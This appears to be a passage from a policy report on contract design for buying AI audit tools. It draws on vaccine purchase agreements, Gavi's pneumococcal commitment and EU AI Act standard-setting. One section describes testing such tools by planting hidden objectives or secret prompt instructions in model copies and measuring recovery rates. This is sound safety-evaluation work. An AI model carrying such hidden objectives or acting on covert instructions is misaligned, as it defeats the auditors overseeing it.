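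Australia signed a contract with Novavax at the end of 2020 and was still renegotiating it four years later. Novavax's *Amendment No. 5 to Advanced Purchase Agreement* (2024) redefined the vaccine as one based on the JN.1 variant that matched WHO's latest recommendation. Novavax would decide whether to sell an updated version for later variants. If it did, Australia had to order it, and those doses counted towards the total it had already agreed to buy. Australia could cancel doses if Novavax announced no update within a set time after a new WHO recommendation and the existing vaccine did not protect strongly against the recommended strain. It could also cancel doses or end the contract if regulatory approval came too late.

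The amendment also covered doses that Australia had cancelled earlier, including about 3 million due in the second quarter of 2024. As compensation, Novavax credited $31 million of the advance payment against future deliveries and agreed to supply some free replacement doses between 2027 and 2029.

Of the four contracts, only the American one with Moderna has a published price that covers variations of the vaccine. The US health department's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract*, dated 15 June 2021, exercised options on the last 200 million of 500 million doses at $16.50 each. It also added, by mutual agreement, a clause on "product variations" that listed what Moderna could deliver under those options. Most of the list is blacked out, so it is unclear whether it included vaccines for new variants. The total value of the contract did not change. In July 2022 the government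 ordered 66 million doses of Moderna's booster adapted to the Omicron variant for $1.74 billion, or about $26 each.

The published terms of these contracts never let the buyer insist on an adapted vaccine, understandably, since no firm could be sure of making one in time. Buyers had better protection against being left with the old product. The Commission and Australia could both cancel doses in some circumstances, though Australia's right to do so depended partly on a recommendation from WHO, which neither Australia nor its supplier controlled.

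### What refitting an audit tool would need

Updating a vaccine for new strains depends on a stable production process, a test trusted in place of a full trial, and surveillance that shows when to change the vaccine. A foundation that wanted to buy audit tools this way would find some of these already in place.

A similar specification for AI safety tools would have the beginnings of a stable process, since firms can refit sparse autoencoders to most new models, sometimes cheaply. But manufacturers have grown influenza vaccine in eggs for some eighty years, whereas sparse autoencoders lost favour with some of their developers within months. The process also needs a regular supply of material. Public laboratories send seed viruses to vaccine makers, but no comparable body gives audit firms the weights or activations of each new leading model.

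Surveillance of AI models is patchy. Anyone can find out when a new model comes out, and METR and others measure what it can do. Companies sometimes publish what they find inside their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody routinely collects examples of hidden faults from models in use and compares them across companies, so an authority would have little evidence for deciding which new kinds of fault a tool should detect.

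No trusted test exists for a refitted autoencoder. The obvious candidate is how well it rebuilds the new model's activations, which is quick to measure, but an autoencoder can do well on common measures of this and still miss what is new in the model.

The foundation could instead plant objectives in copies of the new model and check that the tool finds about as many as before, but this would still require many copies. Suppose the tool finds 90% of planted objectives and the tester has already tried it on 200 altered copies of the old model. The tester would then need about 110 altered copies of the new model to have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of 10 percentage points, using the same kind of confidence interval as the vaccine rule. Making that many for every release would be expensive.

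A bridging test needs an easier measurement that predicts the result of the full test. For example, the tester could put a secret instruction in a model's prompt, such as to favour a certain company, and then ask the model about something else. The audit tool would be given only the model's activations and would have to recover the secret. The tester would not have to train the model under test, so they could try a thousand secrets on each new release.

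The tester would first have to set a pass mark. It would fit good and bad versions of the tool to several older models and record how many secrets and planted objectives each version found. Suppose every version that recovered at least 80% of the secrets also found at least 90% of the planted objectives. The pass mark would then be 80%, serving the same purpose as the 0.35 μg/ml threshold. If a tool refitted to a new model recovered 840 of 1,000 secrets, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 82% to 86%, so the tool would pass.

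Serotype 3 is a good reason not to rely on prompted secrets alone. The model has only just read a secret in its prompt, while a hidden objective comes from training and may leave different traces in the activations. The *AuditBench* results also suggest that one pass mark might not suit every kind of planted behaviour. The tester could therefore add a small direct check by planting objectives in 20 copies of the new model and requiring the tool to find at least 16. A tool that still finds 90% of planted objectives would pass 96% of the time, and one that had dropped to 60% would pass only 5% of the time. A tool that had dropped to 80% would pass more often than not, so the check would catch a large drop but would probably miss a small one.

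The bridge would also be valid only while the new model closely resembled the old ones. An influenza vaccine maker that switches from eggs to mRNA has to run new trials, because regulators' experience with the old process no longer applies. If developers moved to reasoning in internal vectors or to a very different architecture, the link between secrets and objectives might not hold, and the tester would have to go back to the full set of planted objectives. For ordinary releases, the refitting and both tests would have to take weeks at most, because new versions arrive about every two months and a six-month cycle like the one for influenza would leave the tool three releases behind.

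## Clauses that allow a specification to change

Influenza vaccine makers accept a new requirement every year because the change is small and they know when it will come. A foundation that wants to revise the specification of an audit tool in 2028 can't promise its supplier a small change or a known date. If the foundation is free to tighten the requirements after the supplier has invested, it can take away most of the investment's value. If the foundation can't tighten them, it may have to pay $200 million for a tool that nobody can use. An update clause, the contract term that sets out who may change the specification, when and how, divides these risks between the foundation and the supplier.

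### Hold-up

Economists call the supplier's side of the problem hold-up. Kremer and colleagues model it with a firm that builds a vaccine factory and only then bargains with a donor over the price. Let c be the cost of making one more dose, κ the cost of the factory capacity for that dose, and v the most the donor would pay for it. Once the factory exists, the firm can't get κ back, so the two sides bargain over v − c. If the firm's share of this is β, it builds the capacity only if

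β(v − c) ≥ κ, which is the same as v ≥ c + κ/β

A donor that owned the factory would build capacity whenever a dose was worth at least its production and capacity costs combined (v ≥ c + κ). Suppose a dose costs $1 to make and $2 in capacity, and the firm gets half of the difference between the dose's value to the donor and its production cost. The firm will build capacity only for doses worth at least $5 to the donor, although any dose worth more than $3 would justify its cost. As the firm's share falls towards zero, it stops building.

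The model is about price, but a buyer who controls the specification has the same power. Suppose the foundation requires a tool that finds nine in ten hidden objectives, and a firm builds one. The foundation could raise the requirement to 19 in 20, then offer to drop the increase in return for a lower price. A firm with no other buyer would have to accept almost any price. The foundation may not intend to do this, but investors have to be convinced that it won't in 2026, before they fund the firm.

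According to the Center for Global Development's *Promoting private investment in vaccine development* (2005), Project BioShield, an American programme to buy defences against bioterrorism, authorised nearly $6 billion of spending but did not commit the government to a price for any product. A firm that developed one would have had to bargain with a government that wanted to pay as little as possible. Drug companies gave the programme a mixed reception, and many of those interviewed felt that it didn't go far enough.

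### The 2005 model terms

A working group at the Center for Global Development drafted model contracts for vaccine commitments in 2005. In its malaria example, the funder would guarantee $15 a course for up to 200 million courses, or $3 billion in total. The group expected that a decade or more might pass before anyone had a vaccine to submit, so it included several ways for the terms to change.

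The Center for Global Development's *Model term sheet for Framework Agreement* (2005) lets a committee relax a requirement by a two-thirds vote. In the term sheet's example, the committee could lower a vaccine's required effectiveness from 60% to 50% but could not raise it to 70%. The funder can also order a relaxation without a vote. The general test is whether a change would materially increase a developer's costs. The aim was to assure developers that the funder could not change "the rules of the game" after they had signed.

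Relaxing a specification can still hurt a supplier that met the original version. The funder's total payment is capped, so paying for weaker products that qualify under the relaxed version leaves less money for that supplier.

A three-quarters vote gives the committee much more power, allowing it to tighten or loosen the requirements, reduce the funder's total payment or end the agreement. The committee may use this power only if a substantial change in the disease, or in how people treat or prevent it, means that the requirements "no longer achieve the original objectives". For example, if better pesticides greatly reduced malaria, the funder would owe less. A developer can ask a court to decide whether the committee has abused this power, but can't do so for the committee's other decisions. This court review matters more than the larger majority, because on the smallest committee allowed,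 which has five members, two-thirds and three-quarters both come to four votes.

The drafters did not define a substantial change. They meant to set out criteria in a schedule, but the sample malaria terms have only "TBD" under the heading for ending the funder's payments. Vague criteria would be a bigger problem for an AI tool, because a leading AI developer releases a new version about every two months, whereas a treatment that makes a malaria vaccine unnecessary would be rare. If any important change in the models allowed the committee to rewrite the requirements, it could do so most of the time, and suppliers would have little protection apart from the court.

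The model terms also let better products join later. The committee can admit a new vaccine by a two-thirds vote if it is better than the approved one, even if only for some groups of people or local conditions. The new vaccine shares the original total. The working group wanted to reward improvements, but worried that firms would invest less if near copies could take their sales. As another option, it suggested accepting any independently developed vaccine that arrived within about a year of the first.

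This could suit AI tools quite well. A tool for the models of 2029 is clearly superior to one for the models of 2026, so the committee could admit it without tightening the specification, and AI companies could choose between the two. The older tool would keep its approval but lose its customers. However, the buyer saves money this way only if it pays according to use, as vaccine buyers do. If the foundation had promised a lump sum for passing a test, it would already have paid the first supplier.

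A vaccine can lose its approval if it stops meeting the requirements, for instance because manufacturing standards have slipped. For an AI tool, the effect of a clause that allows this depends on how the buyer words the specification. A tool that has to work on a named model will keep passing as long as somebody has a copy of the model, but one that has to work on the leading models at the time of each sale could lose its approval with any new release, even if the specification stays the same.

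The funder may withdraw over slow progress, but only if no developer has reached a given stage by its deadline. The terms list five stages, from the first formal toxicology studies to a signed supply agreement, and leave each deadline blank. If one firm reaches a stage in time, the funder remains committed to all of them.

Finally, the companion terms for the supply agreement require a co-payment, the safeguard that Kremer and colleagues later called a kill switch. The Center for Global Development wanted it partly because circumstances may change after the signing. Better sanitation may have made a vaccine unnecessary by the time it arrives, or the vaccine may have a harmless side effect that people find unacceptable. In these cases purchasers can decline to pay their share, so nobody has to vote on changing the requirements.

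### The loosening-only rule in practice

The pneumococcal commitment kept the ban on tightening the profile and also made relaxing it harder. Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011) let the committee change the profile only to make it "equally or less stringent", and only after deciding that no manufacturer could develop a qualifying vaccine before the offer closed, at the end of 2020 at the latest. GSK and Pfizer already had qualifying vaccines by 2011, so the committee could hardly have reached that conclusion. If a firm had offered a very cheap vaccine that covered 55% of disease, the committee would probably have had to reject it.

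The 2011 terms had no equivalent of the three-quarters vote, so the buyers couldn't demand a better vaccine. They could stop paying for the existing one, though, on rather vague grounds. Gavi and the World Bank could suspend payments if they jointly found an "irremediable dilution" in how far the commitment was meeting its objectives. They would then spend up to 60 working days looking for a remedy, and could cancel if they found none. They could also suspend payments if a vaccine lost its licence or its WHO approval.

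Suppliers also had less protection in other ways than the loosening-only rule suggests. Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment Procedures Memorandum* (2011) required every manufacturer that registered to accept that the committee might reject its vaccine even if the vaccine met the conditions. Manufacturers could not appeal the committee's decisions.

Much of the money was also uncertain. Dalberg's *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), an evaluation commissioned by Gavi, estimated that the donors' binding pledges covered only 23% of the present value of GSK and Pfizer's first contracts. The rest depended on Gavi's future fundraising, but the two firms still spent hundreds of millions of dollars on factories.

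Vaccine manufacturers may have trusted Gavi to keep buying because it had already built a large market for another childhood vaccine without binding pledges. Even so, three of the four manufacturers that Dalberg interviewed said the binding pledges were important to them. A new foundation with no record of buying AI tools would probably have to put more of its promise in writing.

### References to documents that change

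The ban on tightening had a gap, because parts of the profile referred to WHO documents that WHO was free to revise. Gavi had explained in 2008 that scientific advances might refine some criteria, and that future WHO guidelines would apply where the profile indicated. The 2011 list of criteria is inconsistent about this:

| Requirement | Reference | Does later guidance apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Antibody response | WHO's 2005 recommendations "and any subsequent published guidance" | Yes |
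| Multi-dose vials | "WHO policy or guidance" | Apparently |
| Monitoring after launch | Named guidelines "and any relevant published guidance" | Apparently |
| Name and labelling | The same 2005 recommendations, with nothing about later guidance | Not on the wording |
| WHO approval | A procedure with a document number | Not on the wording |

The profile's reference to the approval procedure went out of date. On 9 August 2016 the committee held a conference call about a four-dose vial of Pfizer's vaccine. Gavi's *Advance Market Committee (AMC) Independent Assessment Committee (IAC) Eligibility Determination Meeting* (2016) records WHO's comment that the profile named an obsolete document and should refer to a newer one. A strict reading of the requirement might have excluded every new product, because firms could no longer get approval under the old document. The committee approved the vial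 unanimously during the call, which took 43 minutes.

The mistake was easy to ignore because Pfizer wanted to sell the vial, Gavi wanted to buy it, and WHO had approved it under its current procedure. A buyer that wanted to end the contract might have insisted on the original wording.

Anyone drafting an AI contract would face the same choice of wording. A contract that named METR's February 2026 tasks would already be out of date. If it referred instead to whatever tasks METR was currently using, METR could make the requirement much harder without knowing about the contract.

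Something similar happened to GSK, which had developed a two-dose vial without preservative. Health workers had to throw away any opened vial at the end of the session. According to Dalberg, the vial met the written profile, but WHO officials worried that staff would confuse it with vials they could keep. Earlier multi-dose vaccines without preservative had been freeze-dried, so they were easy to tell apart.

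WHO asked GSK for a year-long field study in Kenya, and partly as a result, other countries introduced the vaccine nearly a year late. GSK complained that it had raised the matter with WHO in 2007 and got no clear answer until the second quarter of 2009. WHO's concern was reasonable, and the committee had not tightened the profile, but GSK faced an extra requirement after it had designed its product. Dalberg suggests that future commitments offer manufacturers a review of open questions before they invest heavily.

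The 2011 terms also let a manufacturer ask the committee to review the long-term price, which applied after the donors' subsidy ran out, if a new law or regulation raised production costs. The committee could refuse, but the clause at least addressed who pays when a requirement becomes stricter.

### A worked case

A simple case shows how much this can matter. Let 100 stand for the foundation's $200 million, so that each unit is $2 million. A supplier has to spend 60 and has an 80% chance of building a tool that meets the specification. If the specification can't change, its expected gain is

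0.8 × 100 − 60 = 20

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that new models make the original requirements useless. If the foundation responds by tightening them, and this disqualifies the tool, the supplier's expected gain becomes

0.8 × 0.7 × 100 − 60 = −4

A sensible firm would not take part. It would break even if the chance of tightening were 25% and lose money if it were higher.

With a fixed specification, the supplier takes part, but the foundation has a 24% chance (0.8 × 0.3) of owing 100 for an unusable tool, an expected waste of 24. If the foundation instead pays the supplier 15 to refit the tool whenever the models have changed, the supplier's gain is again 20, and refitting costs the foundation 3.6 on average (0.24 × 15).

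The foundation could also keep the right to tighten the specification and offer a bigger prize. The prize would have to be about 143 to bring the supplier's expected gain back to 20.

| Contract | Supplier's expected gain | Buyer's expected payment | Chance of a usable tool | Payment per usable tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed specification | 20 | 80 | 56% | 143 |
| Tightening, prize of 100 | −4, so no firm takes part | 0 | 0% | None delivered |
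| Tightening, prize of 143 | 20 | 80 | 56% | 143 |
| Paid refitting | 20 | 83.6 | 80% | 104.5 |

These figures assume that the supplier cares only about its average gain and spends the full 60 before it learns whether the models have changed. They also assume that the change is unrelated to the supplier's chance of success, that both sides agree on when the tool needs refitting, and that refitting always works and costs 15.

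Refitting won't always work, but the supplier can expect a gain even if it usually fails. If the supplier earns no prize when refitting fails, the expected gain is 8 when refitting works half the time, and the supplier breaks even when it works one time in six.

The expected loss of 4 also assumes that the supplier has no chance to refit. A supplier with enough time, money and access to the new models would spend 15 of its own to win 100, for an expected gain of 16.4. The chance to refit is therefore worth 20.4 to the supplier, and having the foundation pay for the refit adds only 3.6. A clause that guaranteed several months' notice and access to the new models could do more to attract firms than a generous fee, although a small firm that had spent all its money would also need the fee.

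### Choosing a clause for an AI safety tool

A rule that the specification can only be loosened is the easiest promise to explain to investors. It would help if the foundation had asked for too much, such as a tool that finds 90% of hidden objectives when the best possible one finds 80%. But many changes in AI models don't simply make a requirement easier or harder. Replacing a 2026 model with a 2029 model in the acceptance test might suit a new firm but ruin one that had spent two years working on the old model.

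The foundation could let suppliers meet the specification on either the old model or the new one, which would always count as a relaxation. It might then pay the full price for a tool that works only on the old model, so this rule leaves the buyer with most of the risk from turnover.

A buyer that may only loosen an existing specification can still set stricter requirements in a new offer. The terms of Gavi's separate subsidy scheme for vaccine manufacturing in Africa listed eight priority vaccines (Gavi, 2024). The amended terms added vaccines for tuberculosis, mpox and respiratory syncytial virus, and left the profiles of the original eight unchanged (Gavi, 2025).

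The scheme's pneumococcal profile requires vaccines to cover at least 13 serotypes, while the old commitment accepted ten. The stricter profile applies only to firms that want the new subsidy. The drawback for the foundation is that it must find new money for a new offer while the old commitment remains in force.

Paid refitting did best in the worked case, but it could encourage a supplier to build a tool that is hard to refit. Suppose the supplier could spend an extra 2 during development to cut the cost of refitting from 15 to 5. If the foundation reimburses whatever the refitting costs, the supplier has no reason to spend the 2. If the foundation pays a fixed fee of 15, the supplier keeps the saving of 10 whenever the tool needs refitting. That saving is worth 2.4 on average, which is more than 2, so the supplier spends the money. A fixed fee is therefore better, but it is hard to set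 years ahead and could be far too low if a new architecture required a new method and not just retraining.

The foundation could instead pay by model generation. It might split the 100 into four payments of 25, one for each year in which the tool works on that year's leading models. It would never pay much for an obsolete tool, and it could write each test shortly before using it.

The hold-up problem would return, however, because after the first payment the supplier would have recovered only 25 of the 60 it had spent, and the rest would depend on tests the foundation had not yet written. A first payment of 70 would cover a successful supplier's costs, but only 30 would then depend on keeping the tool up to date. The designers of the vaccine schemes also favoured early payment. The Center for Global Development's terms allow for higher prices in the first years so that firms can recover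 their investment sooner, and the pneumococcal subsidy went to the first 21% of doses in each contract.

An expiry date limits how far the models can change before the promise ends. In the earlier example, a specification with a 53% chance of surviving three years would have a 73% chance of surviving 18 months. But a promise that lasts 18 months is no use to a firm that needs three years. BioShield's spending authority expired after five years, even though new products were likely to take longer. If the foundation could choose whether to renew the promise, it could also demand a lower price for renewing.

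The milestones in the 2005 terms are fairer, because they let the funder leave only when nobody is making enough progress. They don't help if a firm is making good progress on a tool that has become useless.

The last option is to agree on the changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that contain AI, such as software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. The maker normally needs the FDA's permission before making a significant change. Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan when it first applies for approval. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes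 without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

These plans cover changes to a product, whereas the foundation would need to plan for changes in the models that its supplier's product has to examine. Its contract might include a schedule like this one, in which all the figures are illustrative:

| What happens | What the contract provides |
|---|---|
| A developer retires a named model | The developer's closest current model replaces it in the test |
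| New weights, same architecture | The supplier gets access to the model, 60 days to refit and $5 million |
| New architecture, activations available | The supplier gets access, nine months and $30 million |
| Developers withhold activations | The test moves to the most capable open model |

Suppliers could use such a schedule to estimate their costs before investing, and the foundation would not have to negotiate after every model release. The schedule is therefore the most promising of the five options for routine turnover, especially because it can include paid refitting.

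The schedule is much weaker against changes that nobody foresees. An unlearning contract from early 2024 could easily have provided for new weights, and perhaps for mixtures of experts, but probably not for leaks in a model's written reasoning. The two sides could also disagree about which row of the schedule applies, for example if a new model reasons partly in words and partly in internal vectors.

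The foundation could keep the right to cancel for a change outside the schedule if it repaid what the supplier had spent. In the worked case, suppose the models make the requirements useless 30% of the time, and the foundation then cancels and repays the full 60 whether or not the tool works. The supplier's expected gain is 14 (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 − 60), so it would still take part. The foundation's expected waste falls from 24 to 18. But a foundation that had merely lost interest could claim that the models had changed too much, so the supplier would want somebody else to decide whether they had.

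## Bodies that can revise a specification

A contract can appoint a specification body, meaning a committee or organisation with power to interpret or revise the requirements. If the contract lets the foundation cancel because the models have changed too much, someone else has to decide whether they have, and this body can do so. It can also choose which row of a schedule applies to an unfamiliar model and write a new acceptance test when the old one stops being informative.

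### What the body needs

The body has to understand the tool well enough to distinguish a difficult requirement from an impossible one. For an audit tool, the body's staff should be able to plant a hidden objective in a model, confirm that the model acts on it, and judge whether a new architecture means the tool must be refitted or redesigned.

The body also has to be independent of the buyer and the supplier. A buyer that controls its members can tighten requirements it promised to leave alone, and a supplier that controls them can get an easy test. AI companies have an interest too, because a good audit tool may find faults in their products.

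Access is harder to arrange for audit tools than it was for vaccines. A vaccine maker applying for the subsidy owned the product and could send the committee the file on it. An audit tool is tested on models that belong to other companies, so the body needs agreements with those companies, preferably before the foundation signs anything. It then has to finish each revision while the models the revision is written for are still in use.

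Suppliers need to know what the revising body can't do. If it can change the tool's purpose or the size of the payment, investors have little reason to trust the original promise.

These needs conflict. Many of the people who know most about leading models work for the companies that make them. Wide consultation makes decisions more trustworthy but slower.

### The Independent Assessment Committee

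The pneumococcal commitment had such a body, the Independent Assessment Committee. According to Gavi, its members included specialists in public health, contract law, finance, vaccine effectiveness and delivery, and the economics of health care and the vaccine business. The lawyers and economists were there because the committee could also adjust the long-term price and settle disputes.

Gavi's *Independent Assessment Committee Selection Process* (2009) describes how a panel of five chose the committee's members from people who answered open calls. The panel scored applicants on their experience, their publications, a letter, and what they would add to the mix of skills. Two of the five panelists came from associations of vaccine and drug manufacturers, and the others came from the World Bank, WHO and Gavi. The representative of Gavi, the buyer, had no vote, so the manufacturers' representatives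 held half the votes.

The members were supposed to belong to neither side. Gavi's *Independent Assessment Committee Charter and Bylaws* (2011) let the panel remove any member whose ties to a manufacturer, a donor, Gavi, the World Bank or WHO created a conflict of interest. One early member had to leave in 2008 on joining the Gates Foundation, a donor. But complete separation was difficult in such a small field. The minutes of April 2010 list one member as a consultant for WHO, which assessed the same vaccines, although all the members confirmed that they had no conflict.

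The committee had nine to eleven members and needed seven for a quorum. Members served for up to six years and could serve a second term. The first terms ended at different times, so the membership would not change all at once.

WHO did most of the technical work. The profile had thirteen requirements, and WHO judged eight of them as part of its usual approval process, including safety, antibody response, storage and labelling. Gavi's *AMC Independent Assessment Committee (IAC) Eligibility Determination Meeting* (2010) lists the five left to the committee:

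- The vaccine had to meet the serotype rule.
- It had to protect children under five, and in particular those under two.
- Infants had to need no more than three doses in their first year, with the first possible at six weeks or earlier.
- Health workers had to be able to inject it into muscle or under the skin.
- It had to be a liquid, with a standard dose of half a millilitre.

Most of these are easy to check from a product's documents. The hardest judgement was whether a new vaccine's antibody response was good enough compared with an existing vaccine's, and in 2008 the committee agreed to leave that to WHO. According to Gavi, the split was meant to avoid two parallel reviews of the same requirements.

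The split also made the committee quick. The dates in this table come from Gavi:

| Product | Application | WHO approval | Committee's decision | Days after WHO approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSK, two-dose vial | 9 March 2010 | 19 March 2010 | 16 April 2010 | 28 |
| Pfizer, single dose | 15 January 2010 | 19 August 2010 | 23 August 2010 | 4 |
| Pfizer, four-dose vial | 20 May 2016 | 14 July 2016 | 9 August 2016 | 26 |
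| GSK, four-dose vial | 19 July 2017 | 16 October 2017 | 17 October 2017 | 1 |

All four decisions were unanimous approvals. The members made the first during a five-hour conference call because an Icelandic volcano's eruption had stopped them from meeting in London.

### Whether the committee ever revised a requirement

There is no record that it did. Gavi's list of meetings up to 2017 contains two in 2008 about the profile, two introductory calls in 2009 and the four decisions above. None of them changed a requirement after the committee had approved the profile. The charter called for at least one meeting a year, but the list shows none between August 2010 and August 2016. The list may be incomplete, since the 2016 minutes mention an earlier discussion of Pfizer's four-dose vial that isn't on it.

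The committee could only loosen the profile, and only if no manufacturer could meet it in time. The charter also required a specific recommendation from WHO. The committee could open an inquiry and ask WHO to consider a change, but it could not write a new requirement itself.

The committee did help change the commercial terms. In November 2009 Gavi revised its rules on which countries could receive support, which would have cut expected peak demand by a quarter, or 50 million doses a year. According to Dalberg, Gavi's board and the committee adjusted the terms so that countries losing support could still buy at the agreed price, and the forecast returned to 200 million doses a year.

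Dalberg concluded in 2013 that the need for the committee had "not yet been proven". Some interviewees took its inactivity as a sign that the programme was running smoothly. One thought the committee might have been needed more if WHO, Gavi and UNICEF had been less suited to the work.

A committee that rarely meets can still reassure suppliers, because it protects them from a buyer who might want to change the terms. The pneumococcal committee worked with a nearly fixed profile and two products close to completion, so its record offers almost no evidence about how well a committee can rewrite a requirement as the technology changes. Its rules for appointing and restraining members would still be useful to the foundation.

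### The European standards for the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets general legal requirements and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025, but their joint committee missed the deadline.

The committee's quality-management standard, EN 18286, covers how AI providers organise and check their own work. Public comment was due to open on 10 September 2025 but opened on 30 October, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. Companies could rely on it from 14 October 2026, once the Commission had listed it in the EU's official journal. That was 41 months after the original request and nearly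 a year after the public consultation began.

Other standards are further behind. The cybersecurity draft reached public comment in May 2026, more than eight months late, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* lists its planned publication date as January 2027. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) also went out for comment only in May 2026. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development.

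These delays are not unusual. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms that would cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline shows that lawmakers have amended the Act, which will now take full effect in 2028.

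The standards organisations tried to speed up their work. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that wins the vote at the public comment stage can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes two further measures. Small groups of already active experts would finish the drafts, and the committee would postpone any new proposal outside the Commission's request until it had dealt with the public comments.

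That pause would be a serious drawback for a body that had to keep up with AI models. If researchers had discovered in late 2025 that unlearned knowledge was leaking through models' written reasoning, a proposal to test for such leaks might have had to wait until the committee finished standards it had begun years earlier.

### The Code of Practice

The EU moved faster on its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with part of the Act. Independent experts led the drafting and finished in July 2025, nine months after the Commission appointed them. A statement from the experts appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models.

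The experts recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, so that companies would know when to expect changes. They also wanted to allow emergency updates that take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases. Between updates, they wanted the Commission's AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to apply the Code to new developments, but they worried that nobody there had the job of watching the frontier of AI development.

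Two years between reviews is long compared with how quickly AI models are replaced. The experts named Claude Opus 4 as one of the most advanced models on the market. Eleven months after they finished the Code, Anthropic withdrew the model from its own platforms. The experts also expected a fixed threshold in the AI Act to become outdated. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That threshold covered only a handful of models when the Act passed, but could cover hundreds within a few years.

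### American bodies and a private standard

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST, the government's standards agency. It tests models by agreement with their developers, so it has more of the necessary skill and access than most bodies, but the guidance it publishes is voluntary. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it published a draft guide to managing the misuse of AI models in July 2024. It took six months, until January 2025, to publish a second draft, which was still not final.

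The White House finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing leading models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A secret framework might help officials who test models, but suppliers could not design a product to meet it.

The White House's accord with AI companies, signed in late September 2026, originally had no deadlines. The task force that oversees it adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force agreed on deadlines with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline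 for external auditor*. The controls are meant, among other things, to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

Four months from signing to minimum standards would be very fast, but the standards are internal, so each company will apparently write its own. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

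AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that combines standards, audits and insurance. The company reportedly updates the standard every quarter, but an individual proposal could still wait several quarters before adoption.

### Revision times and model releases

The table compares these times with two measures of turnover: the roughly two months between one company's main releases, and the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6.

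| Text | Period measured | Months | Releases, at one every 2 months | Generations, at one every 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average European standard | Start to finish | 72 | 36 | 5.5 |
| EN 18286 | Request to legal effect | 41 | About 20 | 3.2 |
| EN 18286 | Public comment to legal effect | 11.5 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Code of Practice | Appointment of experts to final text | 9 | 4 or 5 | 0.7 |
| Code of Practice | Suggested interval between reviews | 24 | 12 | 1.8 |
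| US misuse guide | First draft to second draft | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| White House accord | Signing to minimum internal standards | 4 | 2 | 0.3 |
| AIUC-1 | Interval between updates | 3 | 1 or 2 | 0.2 |

The rows measure different things, so they are only roughly comparable. A slow process also harms some texts less than others. EN 18286's advice on how a company should manage its work depends little on which models the company makes, but a list of test models would be out of date before anyone could adopt it.

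A buyer can estimate how old a requirement will be from the drafting time and the time between revisions. Suppose drafting takes D months, a new version appears every R months, and each version reflects the models that were current when drafting began. The text in force is then between D and D + R months out of date, and D + R/2 on average. With nine months of drafting and two years between versions, the average is 21 months and the maximum is 33. The Code anticipated that later reviews would be lighter, which would reduce both figures. For a body that drafted for one month and published quarterly, the average would be 2.5 months and the maximum four.

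### What happens to products that are already certified

A new standard can make existing products non-compliant as soon as it takes effect, unless the body allows a transition. The transition was very slow for FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware or software that encrypts data. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information have to use modules certified under this standard.

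NIST published the second version, FIPS 140-2, in 2001 and began work on a successor in 2005. It issued drafts in 2007 and 2009, but FIPS 140-3 was not approved until March 2019. Laboratories could submit products under the new version from September 2020, and NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list. Agencies may keep using products on that list in existing systems but are not supposed to choose them for new ones.

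Suppliers therefore had seven and a half years between the approval of the new standard and the end of the old one. This protected their investment, but for most of that time agencies could keep buying products that met only the 2001 requirements.

Certification can also lag behind repairs, and this problem would be worse for AI tools. A certificate covers a particular version of a module, so a supplier that repairs a security flaw may have to get the repaired version approved. Until then, buyers have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. Buyers of an audit tool that needs refitting every two months would almost always face such a choice, unless the body certified the refitting procedure as well as the finished tool.

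The foundation could still borrow the idea of a transition period but make it much shorter. A supplier that had passed the old test would keep the money it had already earned, and could have six months to pass the new one before losing further sales.

### The risks of a slow body and a fast one

If a body is slow to revise a specification, the buyer is left with an old requirement. For example, if the foundation's body took 41 months to change a test, the three-year contract would end before the first revision.

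A body that revises its specification often could deter suppliers. In the worked case, the supplier breaks even at a 25% risk of losing the prize to a tighter specification. If the body revises the test once in three years, that revision can carry the whole 25% risk. If it revises quarterly, each of the twelve revisions can carry a risk of only about 2.4% (0.976^12 ≈ 0.75), so the changes have to be much gentler.

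Speed can also make capture easier, because a body in a hurry has less time to consult people outside a small circle. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the European committee warned that its fast track could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The European Ombudsman had already received a complaint about the committee's transparency and mix of experts. In November 2026, the Ombudsman called on the Commission to improve matters (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

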